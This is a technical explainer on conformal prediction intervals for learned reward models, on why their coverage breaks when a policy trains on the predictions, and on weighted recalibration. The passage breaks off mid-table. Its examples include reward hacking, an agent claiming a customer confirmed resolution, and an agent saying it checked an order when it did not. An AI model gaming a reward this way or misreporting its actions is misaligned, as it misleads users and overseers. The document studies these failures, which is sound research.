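# Conformal Prediction Intervals for Learned Rewards When the Policy Changes

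## What does a conformal interval around a predicted reward guarantee?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts an interval around a model's prediction so that the interval contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The probability holds for any model, however badly it fits, as long as new cases resemble those used to measure the model's errors. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method in the late 1990s. It suits neural networks well because it requires no theory of how they make mistakes.

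Conformal prediction can be applied to reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error towards higher reward. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action or response in each situation. For many tasks the only useful reward is an expert's judgement, and experts cannot judge every attempt. Developers therefore train a reward model on the judgements they have and use it to predict the rest. Its predictions contain errors, and a policy trained on them can drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. An interval around each predicted reward would show how far to trust the prediction. But training changes the policy, so new attempts become less and less like the ones the experts scored. To see what part of the guarantee is lost as a result, we first need to state the guarantee for a fixed policy.

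Suppose a software agent handles refund requests. An episode is one request, from the customer's opening message to the agent's last action. Experts read 250 episodes and score each from 0 to 10. The policy that produced these episodes is the reference policy. A reward model is trained on 200 of them and then scores tens of thousands of episodes that no expert will read. The other 50 expert-scored episodes form the calibration set, which is used only to measure the reward model's errors.

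### The procedure and its proof

Split conformal prediction, the most common version of the method, takes four steps. In these steps, f(x) is the predicted reward of episode x, y is the expert's label, n is the number of calibration labels, and α is the acceptable miss rate.

1. Train the reward model on the training episodes and freeze it.
2. For each calibration episode, compute the absolute error |y − f(x)|.
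3. Sort the n errors and take the one whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new episode, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With n = 50 and α = 0.1, the rank is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, rounded up to 46. If the 46th smallest error is 1.8 points, the interval for an episode with a predicted reward of 6.5 is 4.7 to 8.3.

The calibration episodes must be ones the model never trained on, because a model's errors on its training data are usually smaller than its errors on new data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, also describe a "full" version that needs no split, but it retrains the model for every candidate value of the new label, which is infeasible for a large reward model. They also warn that comparing two reward models' errors on the calibration set and keeping the better model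 loses the guarantee, because the calibration labels then helped choose the model.

The proof uses the rank of the new episode's error among all 51 errors, the other 50 being the calibration errors. The new error exists even though nobody can compute it without the expert's label. If no two of the 51 errors are equal, and the 51 episodes are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged, then the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 51. The interval contains the expert's label exactly when the new error is no larger than the 46th smallest calibration error. This happens when at most 45 calibration errors are smaller than the new error, so its rank is at most 46. The probability is 46/51, or about 0.902.

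For general n, the same count gives a coverage (the probability that the interval contains the label) of at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1). Ties can only raise coverage. The "+1" in step 3 is needed to reach 1 − α. Without it, a 90% interval from 50 errors would use the 45th smallest error, giving a coverage of only 45/51, or 0.882.

The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the reward model. A poor model has large errors, so q is large and the intervals are wide. A finite interval requires at least 9 calibration labels for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With only eight labels, the required rank for 90% coverage is 8.1, rounded up to nine. There is no ninth error, so the only valid interval is the whole number line.

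### What has to be exchangeable

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. In the refund example, exchangeability holds if the developers pick the 250 episodes at random from the reference policy's traffic, split them at random, and use the intervals on further episodes of the same policy. It fails if the experts choose the episodes that look interesting, and in general it also fails if the new episodes come from a different policy. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) put conformal intervals around a reward model's predictions for language-model responses, holding out 20% of each dataset's training split for calibration. They prove coverage by the same rank argument, assuming that the responses seen during policy training are exchangeable with the calibration data. They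 acknowledge that reliability may suffer if the policy changes a lot.

Exchangeability must hold between whole episodes, because the steps within an episode come in an order and share a customer, a problem and often a mistake. Shuffling steps between episodes would therefore change the joint probability. If experts score every step in 50 episodes of 200 steps, the calibration set contains 10,000 errors but only 50 exchangeable units. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), on learned models of physical systems, likewise notes that standard split conformal prediction assumes exchangeable scores and needs adapting before it applies to time series.

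The simplest fix is to reduce each episode to one number, such as the error in its total reward or its largest error at any step, so that the calibration set has 50 members again. Using the largest error gives a band that contains all the step labels of a new episode at once with 90% probability, but the band is wider. Sampling five responses to each of ten prompts causes a similar problem, because responses to the same prompt tend to be easy or hard together. For new prompts, that calibration set is closer to ten examples than to fifty.

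### Coverage with one particular calibration set

The figure of 0.902 is an average over random draws of both the next episode and the 50 calibration episodes. But a developer draws the calibration set once and then uses the same q for tens of thousands of episodes. If the errors on those 50 episodes happen to be unusually small, every interval is too narrow.

When the episodes are independent draws, the size of this effect can be calculated exactly. Vovk (2012) derived it from the binomial distribution in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) state it in a convenient form in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. If there are no ties, the long-run coverage from one random calibration set follows a Beta distribution. For n = 50 and α = 0.1, this distribution is Beta(46, 5), with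 mean 0.902 and standard deviation about 0.041. About 43% of calibration sets of this size give intervals with true coverage below 90%, about 11% give less than 85%, and about 2% give less than 80%.

A developer who wants more assurance about the one calibration set in hand can use a larger error from the list:

| Calibration error used (of 50) | Average coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 90% |
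|---|---|---|
| 46th smallest | 0.902 | 43% |
| 47th smallest | 0.922 | 25% |
| 48th smallest | 0.941 | 11% |
| 49th smallest | 0.961 | 3% |
| Largest | 0.980 | 0.5% |

Using the second-largest error therefore gives at least 90% coverage with roughly 97% confidence. How much this widens the interval depends on how heavy the tail of the reward model's errors is, and with 50 labels the largest few errors can be far apart. Adding labels helps slowly, because the spread in coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples as a rule of thumb, which typically puts coverage between 0.88 and 0.92, but labeling that many requires a lot of expert reading.

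### A lower bound on the reward

Overestimates are the more dangerous errors for policy training, because training raises the probability of whatever scores well. A one-sided version of the method addresses them by replacing the absolute error with the signed overestimate f(x) − y, taking the value of the same rank, and subtracting it from the prediction. By the same rank argument, the expert's label is at or above the resulting bound with probability at least 1 − α. If the 46th smallest overestimate is 1.2 points, a predicted reward of 6.5 has a 90% lower bound of 5.3. The correction can be negative if the reward model consistently scores too low, in which case the lower bound is above the prediction.

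The lower end of the ordinary two-sided interval is also a valid 90% lower bound, though it may be looser than necessary. Absolute errors don't record direction, so the 10% of misses may all fall on one side. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) shows how to control the two sides separately. With 50 labels, allowing a 5% miss rate on each side means taking the 49th smallest error in each direction.

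Some evidence suggests that the direction matters in practice. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) studied process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a language model's reasoning. These scores were often too high when read as the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer, especially for weaker language models and for harder problems unlike the training data. The researchers retrained the scoring layer to predict several quantiles of the success probability, and used a low quantile as a cautious estimate when deciding how many attempts to sample. This does not settle whether a cautious estimate also makes a good training reward.

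### Intervals whose width varies

The basic procedure gives every episode an interval of the same width, 2q. A routine refund and a complicated dispute over three orders both get plus or minus 1.8 points, which is too wide for the refund and probably too narrow for the dispute. The remedy is to change the nonconformity score, which measures how badly a label fits the prediction. The rank argument still holds for any score computed by a fixed rule.

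One option is to divide the error by an estimate of uncertainty, u(x). This could be the disagreement among several reward models, or a second network's prediction of the size of the reward model's error. The interval becomes f(x) plus or minus q·u(x), where q now comes from the sorted ratios. If q is 2, an episode with u = 0.4 gets an interval of plus or minus 0.8, and one with u = 1.5 gets plus or minus 3. If u predicts the real errors poorly, the intervals keep their coverage, but their widths don't indicate which predictions are less accurate.

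Conformalized quantile regression, the method of Romano and colleagues, starts from a model that predicts two quantiles of the label instead of one central value, the 5% and 95% quantiles for a 90% interval. The model is trained with the pinball loss. At the 5% level, this loss penalizes a prediction that is too high 19 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, which pushes the prediction down to where only one label in twenty should lie below it. The resulting interval already varies in width, but its coverage is not guaranteed in a finite sample, and they found that neural networks' quantile intervals can fall well short of the target.

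The conformal step corrects the model's interval. The score is the distance from the label to the nearer end of the interval, counted as positive if the label lies outside and negative if it lies inside. Suppose the model gives 5 to 8 for some episode. An expert's label of 9 scores +1, and a label of 7 scores −1. If the score of the required rank is 0.6, every interval grows by 0.6 at both ends, so 5 to 8 becomes 4.4 to 8.6. If the score of that rank is negative, every interval shrinks. Romano and colleagues compared three methods at 90% target coverage on simulated data whose noise varied with the input. The average interval length was 2.91 for fixed-width intervals, 2.86 with scaled errors, and 1.99 for their method. All three covered about 91% of the labels.

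Pan and colleagues use a related method in which the model predicts many quantiles, and the score counts how many neighbouring quantiles an interval must span to reach the label. They tested whether the reward model is more accurate on responses with narrow intervals. On the HelpSteer dataset, the predictions explained 54% of the variance in the labels among the half of test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty. The figure was 41% with conformalized quantile regression, 38% with plain split conformal prediction and 36% for a random half. These figures measure how well each method ranks responses by uncertainty, not its coverage. A varying width is meant to provide this ranking, for which a constant width is of little use.

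### The label and the average label

The interval is meant to contain the label an expert would give, including whatever is arbitrary in that label. Two experts may score the same episode 6 and 8, and one expert may give it both scores on different days. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted the experts' average score would need an interval wide enough for this variation. If labels are normally distributed around their average with a standard deviation of 1 point, the narrowest 90% interval is plus or minus 1.64 points, and more training data will not narrow it.

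Policy training usually aims to maximize the average label, but the interval may not contain that average. Suppose 92% of experts would give a type of episode 10, and the other 8%, who notice a buried mistake, would give it 0, so the average is 9.2. If the reward model predicts 10, an interval containing only 10 has 92% coverage but excludes the average. A "90% lower bound" of 10 on the label is also valid, even though it is higher than the average reward.

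*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) cites earlier results showing that no similar method can give an informative confidence band for the average label without assumptions about the distribution. If the labels only record which of two outputs is better, we also don't observe a numerical reward for an interval to contain.

### Coverage on average over episodes

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that the 90% coverage is an average over all the episodes that might come up. Coverage can therefore be very uneven across types of episode. If nine in ten refund requests are routine and the rest are disputed, intervals that contain the reward for every routine request and miss it for every disputed one still have 90% coverage.

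If a subgroup makes up a share δ of episodes, its miss rate is at most α/δ, because its misses count toward the overall miss rate, which is at most α. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses this calculation in a related proof. With α = 0.1, a subgroup that makes up half the episodes has a miss rate of at most 20%. For one that makes up a tenth, the bound is 100%, so the guarantee doesn't protect it.

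Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can usefully guarantee conditional coverage, meaning 90% coverage at each particular input. Vovk, and also Lei and Wasserman, proved that any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly. For continuous inputs, that means almost every input. The calibration set then almost surely contains no exact copy of the episode being predicted. Another distribution could match the true one except in a tiny neighbourhood of this episode, where the labels take some arbitrary value. We can't tell the two distributions apart from the data, and the method has to work under both. The interval must therefore include that arbitrary value with probability 90%, and the same holds for every other value. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a method can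 do as well by ignoring the data and reporting the whole number line with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise.

The theorem exempts inputs that have a positive probability of recurring, because one can calibrate on past copies of them. Text is discrete, so strictly speaking every transcript of a refund request is exempt. But long transcripts almost never repeat, so the exemption is of no practical use.

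Relaxing the coverage requirement helps only if it is relaxed a good deal. Barber and colleagues showed that to guarantee 90% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however it is defined, one can do essentially no better than report 99% intervals for everybody. With 50 calibration labels, a 99% conformal interval is infinite. Naming a few groups in advance and calibrating within each does work. Routine requests and disputes then have their own sorted lists of errors, and each group needs at least 9 labels for a finite 90% interval. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists group-wise calibration among the current ways around the impossibility result, along with a weaker definition that requires coverage errors to average to zero under a chosen weighting of the inputs.

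The remaining option is to make an assumption about the reward model. Pan and colleagues prove that their intervals approach conditional coverage as the calibration set grows, if the reward model's predicted quantiles converge to the true ones. That is a strong assumption when the reward model's errors are the reason for wanting intervals.

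## Why does the guarantee fail when the policy changes?

After the refund agent trains on the predicted rewards, it writes different messages, offers different settlements and ends conversations at different points, so its episodes are no longer exchangeable with the calibration episodes. How far coverage falls depends on which outputs become more common and how often the intervals missed the label for those outputs before the policy changed.

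### What a policy update changes

Each labelled example has three parts: a situation x (the customer's request), the policy's output a (what the agent does about it) and the expert's label y. The probability of seeing a particular combination is

p(x) × π(a | x) × p(y | x, a).

The first factor is the frequency of the situation, the second is the policy, and the third is the distribution of labels that experts would give to that output in that situation. Training changes only the second factor, replacing the reference policy π₀ with a new policy π₁. In a long episode, the customer's replies add more factors, but these also stay the same if customers react to a given conversation as they did before. Dividing the new probability by the old one therefore leaves only the policy ratio, w = π₁(a | x) / π₀(a | x). For an episode of many actions, w is the product of the ratios for the individual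 actions. Because the reward model takes both x and a as input, this is a covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels for a given input does not.

Now fix the intervals, and let M equal 1 when an interval misses the label and 0 when it contains it. The miss rate under the new policy is the sum of p(x) π₁(a | x) p(y | x, a) M over all combinations. Multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(a | x) gives

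miss rate under π₁ = average of w × M under π₀.

The miss rate under the new policy weights each miss by the ratio of that output's frequency under the new policy to its frequency under the reference policy. Suppose the reference agent settles 90% of requests with a standard refund and 10% with a goodwill credit. The intervals miss the label for 5% of refunds and 55% of credits, so the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 10%. Training then raises credits to half of all settlements. Misses on credits now have a weight of 5 and misses on refunds a weight of 5/9, so the miss rate rises to 30%, although the reward model and the intervals haven't changed.

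Since w averages 1 under the reference policy, the change in the miss rate equals the covariance of w and M. Coverage therefore falls only if the new policy favours outputs whose labels the intervals tend to miss, and it can also rise. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022) observed both in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*. They calibrated 90% prediction sets on 5,000 decisions by one policy and applied them unchanged to other policies. In a simulated task with four actions, coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.87 and then 0.85 as the policies moved further apart. On a Microsoft dataset of website recommendations, it rose from 0.91 to 0.96. But there, the original policy chose the site that a classifier rated most relevant in half of its recommendations, and the most distant new policy did so in only 10%. Training on predicted rewards moves a policy in the opposite direction, towards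 the highest-rated outputs.

### How far coverage can fall

We can bound miscoverage under the new policy in two simple ways without knowing where the misses are. One uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A miss is an event, so its probability can rise by at most this distance, and miscoverage is at most α plus the distance. In the refund example, credits go from 10% to 50% of settlements, so the distance is 0.4 and the bound is 50%.

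The other bound applies if the policy ratio never exceeds some number B. The average of w × M is then at most B times the average of M, so miscoverage is at most Bα. With B = 5, this bound is also 50%. Actual miscoverage was 30%, but it would have equaled both bounds if the intervals had missed the label for every credit and for no refund. Like α itself, both bounds hold only on average over calibration sets.

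For language models, these bounds soon become useless. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. With α = 10%, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a distance of 0.1 and so a miss rate of 20%. At 2 nats, the inequality allows a distance of 1, which is the maximum possible. The ratio grows even faster with length. If the new policy makes each token of a 500-token reply just 1% more likely, the ratio for that reply is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, and Bα already reaches 100% at B = 10.

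In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) prove the total variation bound with a small extra allowance for the size of the calibration set, and compare it with measured coverage. Their language model answers each question several times, and a conformal procedure turns the answers into a set meant to contain the correct one. They calibrated the procedure on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a target of 88%. Coverage was 87.9% on new GSM8K problems, 76.8% on the harder MATH-500 and 70.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They estimated the distance between GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond at 0.29, which would guarantee coverage of at least 58.5%. But they based this estimate on three summary features, such as word overlap with the calibration questions, and a distance between summaries can only understate the distance between the questions. Grade-school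 arithmetic and graduate science hardly overlap, so the true distance must be close to 1 and the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The measured drop in coverage is still informative, although it comes from a change of questions rather than a change of policy.

One can also bound the reward model's error directly, as *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) does for RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In RLHF, a language model trains on the predictions of a reward model fitted to human preferences. The coverage coefficient C is the square root of the average of w² under the distribution that supplied the reward model's training data. The average error under the new policy is at most C times the root-mean-square error on that distribution. In the refund example C is 1.67, so a reward model with a root-mean-square error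 of 1 point on the reference policy's episodes could be wrong by up to 1.67 points on average after training. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives this bound, also bounds miscoverage by C√α, which is 53% here.

Tang and colleagues also allow the prompts to change. They show that C is at most a coefficient for the prompts multiplied by the policy's coefficient at the worst prompt. Their full bound on the gap between a policy's measured and true performance includes sampling errors as well, which shrink as developers evaluate more prompts and responses. More evaluation does not reduce the reward-shift term. Reducing it takes a more accurate reward model, or training data closer to what the new policy produces.

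### Why optimization is worse than drift

Training on predicted rewards makes w and M correlated because it makes outputs with high predictions more likely, and a prediction can be high because the output is good or because the reward model overrates it. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. If the policy changed for reasons unrelated to the reward model's errors, w and M would be uncorrelated and coverage would stay about the same.

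A normal distribution shows how quickly this affects coverage. Suppose that across the reference policy's outputs, the expert's label and the reward model's error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. A 90% lower bound is then the prediction minus 1.28 points. The usual training objective is the predicted reward minus a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference policy. As Khalaf and colleagues recall, the policy that maximizes it has a ratio proportional to exp(λf), where f is the predicted reward and λ grows as the penalty weakens. In this example, that policy raises the average label and the average error by the same amount, λ points each:

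| λ | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average label | Average overestimate | Lower bound fails on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 76% |

The policy improves throughout, but by 4 nats the bound is wrong three times out of four. Coverage can therefore collapse even without reward hacking, where the predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

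Selection can also break the guarantee, even without training. In best-of-N selection, a language model generates N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. Suppose a lower bound fails on 10% of ordinary responses and N is 16. If failures are independent, and every response whose bound fails outranks every response whose bound holds, then the bound holds for the selected response only when it holds for all 16. It therefore fails on 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, of selected responses. The failure rate is 34% with N = 4 and 99.9% with N = 64. This is a worst case, since in practice some responses whose bounds hold will outrank some whose bounds fail. If the response were picked at random, the bound would fail 10% of the time for any N.

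Training algorithms that compare responses can add to the problem. GRPO, a common one, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and reinforces each according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Pan and colleagues give an example with four responses to a request for a "brief and practical tip". A concise, useful answer received a predicted reward of 8, while a long one full of bold type and buzzwords received 20, which raised the average to 9. The update therefore pushed the policy away from the useful answer and strongly towards the overrated one.

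### What the policy ratio leaves out

The guarantee can also fail when the new policy often produces outputs that are missing from the calibration data. Suppose the agent learns to close conversations with "The customer has confirmed that this is resolved", a sentence that the reward model overrates and that the reference policy wrote once in 1,000 episodes. A calibration set of 50 episodes has a 95% chance of containing no example. Even if the intervals missed the label every time the sentence appeared, this would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the reference policy's miss rate. If the new policy writes the sentence in half its episodes, the ratio for those episodes is 500, and those misses alone make half of all intervals fail.

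If the reference policy could never produce an output, the ratio is undefined for that output, and the average of w × M omits it. Taufiq et al. and Tang et al. both exclude this case by assumption. Language models usually give at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so the assumption can hold formally even when the calibration set contains no relevant examples.

The third factor, p(y | x, a), can also change. If the experts become stricter over the months and give every episode one point less, each overestimate grows by a point, even if the policy has not changed. The factor can also change when the label depends on something missing from the reward model's input. Suppose the agent tells customers "I have checked your order", and the experts can see from its logs whether it did, but the reward model receives only the messages. Experts give 9 if the agent checked and 3 if it did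 not. The reference agent had checked 95% of the time, so the average label for this message was 8.7. If the new agent checks only half the time, the average is 6. The message is the same and its policy ratio may be 1, so the change cannot be detected from the reward model's input. Taufiq and colleagues rule this out by assuming no unmeasured confounding, meaning that no hidden variable affects both the policy's choice and the outcome.

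Finally, if the calibration labels were used to train or choose the new policy, w depends on the calibration errors, so replacing the reference policy's miss rate with α is no longer valid.

### Measurements

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied how often optimization by best-of-N selection makes real reward models fail. They used a public collection of answers that a program can check, with 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models, on five tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Thirteen reward models scored the responses, which makes 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, Gui and colleagues compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scored responses to a prompt with the share among all 32. A negative difference means that the highest-scored responses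 are correct less often than responses picked at random.

Six of the 65 combinations had a negative difference, all on the programming task MBPP+. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at best-of-2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at best-of-32 (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0). With three other reward models, any selection lowered accuracy, and best-of-32 was 7.6 to 17.1 points less accurate than a single random response. In a separate test with 256 answers per problem on two mathematics datasets, none of four reward models showed a statistically clear decline when given both the question and the answer. Severe failures therefore seem uncommon and concentrated in particular tasks, although the public collection dates from 2024 and newer reward models may differ.

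An ordinary evaluation could easily miss these failures, because errors in the top 1% of responses by predicted reward barely affect an average over all responses, even though about 47% of best-of-64 picks come from that 1%. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top share δ of scores can change the average true reward of the pick by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ times the range of rewards, the same expression as in the best-of-16 example. The scores alone gave no useful warning either. A measure of the top scores' spread did worse than chance at predicting where a limit on N would help. The comparison of top responses with the average predicted this very well, and so did the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy, but both need correctness labels.

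The study measures the true reward of the selected answers, not interval coverage, and the table above shows that coverage can fall while the true reward rises. According to the study's theory, a larger N never lowers the average true reward when errors are normal and independent of a bounded true reward. When errors have heavy tails, meaning extreme overestimates are more common, the average true reward eventually falls back to that of a random pick as N grows. In simulations with N up to 512, the average true reward declined for the four heaviest-tailed error distributions at every level of correlation tested.

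No published study seems to have tracked the coverage of unadjusted reward intervals while a policy trains on the predictions. The closest is *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026), which trained GPT-2-small, a small language model from 2019, to pick one of ten words, with a reward set by a hidden ranking rule. Across eight ways of turning intervals into a training signal, average coverage during training was between 92.6% and 94.4%, against a target of 90%. But the procedure reweights the calibration data at every update, and the paper reports no comparison without reweighting, so it is unknown how much coverage loss the reweighting prevented. The figures also pool the whole training run, so high coverage early on could mask low coverage at the end. Even the best version of the policy chose the top word only 39% of the time, against 10% by chance.

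Fayyazi and colleagues checked the coverage of their answer sets at intervals during training. Every 50 steps, they sampled new answers to the same 200 calibration questions from the current policy and recalibrated. Coverage fell short of the target by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is closer than expected because calibration sets of that size typically make coverage vary by 2 points or more. The theory predicts good coverage here, since the calibration answers again come from the policy in use. Recalibrating required no new labels, because a mathematics question keeps its correct answer whatever the model writes. An expert's score for a refund episode applies only to that episode, so recalibrating for the refund agent would require new expert labels each time.

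## Can reweighting the calibration data restore coverage?

The experts' existing labels can also be used to estimate the new policy's miss rate, because that rate is the average of w × M under the reference policy. The calibration episodes can therefore stand in for the new policy's episodes if each one is weighted in proportion to its policy ratio. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) developed this idea into weighted conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* and proved a finite-sample guarantee for it. The method changes only the rule that picks q from the sorted errors, so the reward model and the calibration errors stay the same.

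### The weighted quantile

The unweighted method gives the n calibration examples and the new example equal shares of 1/(n + 1). The weighted method makes each example's share proportional to its weight. If calibration example i has weight wᵢ, the calibration weights add up to S, and the new example has weight w, then calibration example i has a share of wᵢ/(S + w) and the new example has a share of w/(S + w). The new example's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The half-width q is the smallest calibration error for which the errors up to and including it have a combined share of at least 1 − α. If all the calibration errors together have a share below 1 − α, q is infinite.

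Suppose α is 0.2 and the nine calibration errors are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Without weights, the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the half-width is 0.8. Now suppose the new policy makes the six outputs with the smallest errors half as likely and the three with the largest errors twice as likely. The weights are then 0.5 and 2, and they add up to 9. The half-width also depends on the weight of the new output:

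| Errors up to | Total weight | Share if the new output has weight 2 | Share if it has weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 27% | 23% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 45% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 7 | 64% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 82% | 69% |

For a new output with weight 2, the share first reaches 80% at an error of 0.9, so the half-width is 0.9. For one with weight 4, all nine errors together have only 69% of the total weight, so the interval is infinite, which on a scale from 0 to 10 means it covers the whole scale.

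In general, the interval is infinite when the new example's share of the total weight is more than α. This happens when its weight w is greater than S × α/(1 − α), where S is the total calibration weight. In this example the limit is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25. For 90% coverage the limit is S/9, so with equal weights a finite interval needs at least nine labels. Because the policy ratio averages 1 under the reference policy, S is usually close to the number of labels n. With 50 labels, a 90% interval therefore becomes infinite at a ratio of about 5.6.

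Reweighting can also narrow the intervals. If the six smallest errors had weight 2 and the three largest had weight 0.5, a new output with weight 0.5 would get a half-width of 0.6.

In the refund example, a credit has a weight of 5 and a refund 5/9, so a calibration set with 45 refunds and 5 credits has a total weight of 50. A new credit adds 5 to this total, and its share is 5/55, or 9.1%. That is just small enough for a finite 90% interval, but q must be the largest of the 50 errors. If the calibration set contained three credits or fewer, every new credit would get an infinite interval. A random set of 50 episodes has a 25% chance of containing so few.

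### Why the weights work

The proof resembles the rank argument for the unweighted method. Suppose someone shows us the 51 episodes in the refund example, with their labels, but doesn't tell us which one is new. If all 51 came from the same policy, each would be equally likely to be the new one. Here, 50 came from the reference distribution p and one from the new distribution, which is w × p. The joint probability of the data, if episode i is the new one, is therefore

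p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(z₅₁) × w(zᵢ).

The product of the p terms is the same whichever episode is new, so the probability that episode i is the new one is its weight divided by the sum of all 51 weights. If there were only one refund and one credit, the odds would be 9 to 1 that the credit is the new one. Tibshirani and colleagues call this property weighted exchangeability, which requires the joint density to be a product of one weight function for each example and a function that does not depend on the examples' order.

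The new error is thus a random draw from the 51 errors, with the shares as probabilities. By the definition of a quantile, it is at or below the weighted 1 − α quantile of those errors with probability at least 1 − α. The developer doesn't know the new error, so the calculation uses infinity in its place. Raising one error can't lower the quantile, so the interval still contains the label with probability at least 1 − α. Averaging over all possible sets of 51 episodes gives the guarantee.

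Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the weighted method, unlike the unweighted one, has no general upper limit on coverage, because a single example may have a large share of the total weight and coverage can overshoot by about that share. Taufiq and colleagues show that the overshoot shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n if the average squared weight is finite and there are no ties.

### The policy ratio as the weight

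For a reward model, the weight is the policy ratio, because a policy update changes only the policy's contribution to the probability of an input. For a single-step choice, such as one reply to one message, a developer who has both policies can compute this ratio exactly. A language model gives a probability for each token, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the reply. If the log-probability is −42.0 under the reference policy and −41.3 under the new one, the ratio is e^0.7, or about 2. Each log-probability must be computed with the sampling settings, such as temperature, that the policy uses to produce its replies.

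After a policy update, the developer only has to run the new policy over the 50 stored episodes and recompute the weights, which takes seconds and no expert time. The guarantee then holds for the updated policy under the same conditions as before: experts still judge a given output the same way, the reference policy could have produced any output the new one produces, and nobody used the calibration labels to choose the new policy. For episodes with many actions, the product of the ratios is still the correct weight, but it can vary enormously.

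A common factor in all the weights cancels, so the developer only needs to know them up to a constant. Under the usual training objective, the best policy's ratio is proportional to exp(λf), but the constant differs from prompt to prompt. It therefore does not cancel, and exp(λf) alone is not a valid weight.

Best-of-N selection also has a policy ratio, although no network outputs it. If a share u of the reference policy's responses to a prompt have a lower predicted reward than a given response, and there are no ties, the ratio is N × uᴺ⁻¹. For N = 16, the ratio is 16 for a response with the highest possible predicted reward and about 0.0005 for a median one. With 50 labels and a total calibration weight near 50, a 90% interval is infinite for any response in roughly the top 7% by predicted reward, and about two-thirds of best-of-16 picks are in that group.

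A developer can sometimes do without weights when there are only a few possible actions. If the agent chooses credits at random, regardless of the request, all credits have the same ratio and so do all refunds, so the weights cancel within each group. Calibrating credits and refunds separately then keeps coverage however the mix changes later. But a set of 50 episodes contains only about five credits, too few for a finite 90% interval. If the new policy also changes which customers get credits, the ratio varies within the group and the weights are necessary again. Separate calibration is also hard to apply to free-form replies, which don't fall into a few natural groups.

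### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make coverage vary more from one calibration set to the next, because a few errors largely determine q. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative as the weighted set, and the usual formula is

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

The nine weights in the example above give 81/13.5 = 6. For 45 refunds and 5 credits, the formula gives 18, so after training the 50 labels count as about 18. With large samples, the effective sample size is close to n divided by the average squared ratio, or about n/C², where C is the coverage coefficient of Tang and colleagues. The width of the intervals depends largely on how fast the effective sample size falls as the KL divergence grows.

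The formula is a rule of thumb, and it can be badly wrong when the calibration set contains none of the outputs that the new policy favours. In the earlier example, the reference policy wrote a closing sentence in one of 1,000 episodes, and the new policy writes it in half. If none of the 50 calibration episodes contains the sentence, they all have the same weight, about 0.5, so the effective sample size is still 50. But a new episode containing the sentence has a weight of 500, far above the limit of 25/9, so half of the new policy's episodes get infinite intervals. The coverage guarantee still holds, but those intervals are useless. A developer should also check how many of the new policy's outputs have infinite intervals, which requires no labels.

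### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils. They predicted the sound level from five inputs, including frequency, angle of attack and displacement thickness. In each of 5,000 trials, they split the data at random, using a quarter to fit a linear regression, a quarter (about 376 measurements) for calibration and half for testing. To create a shift, they resampled the test set to create a second one, with probabilities that favoured low frequencies and high displacement thicknesses. Because they chose these probabilities, they knew the exact weights.

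The target was 90%, and the average coverage over the 5,000 trials was as follows:

| Method | Test set | Average coverage |
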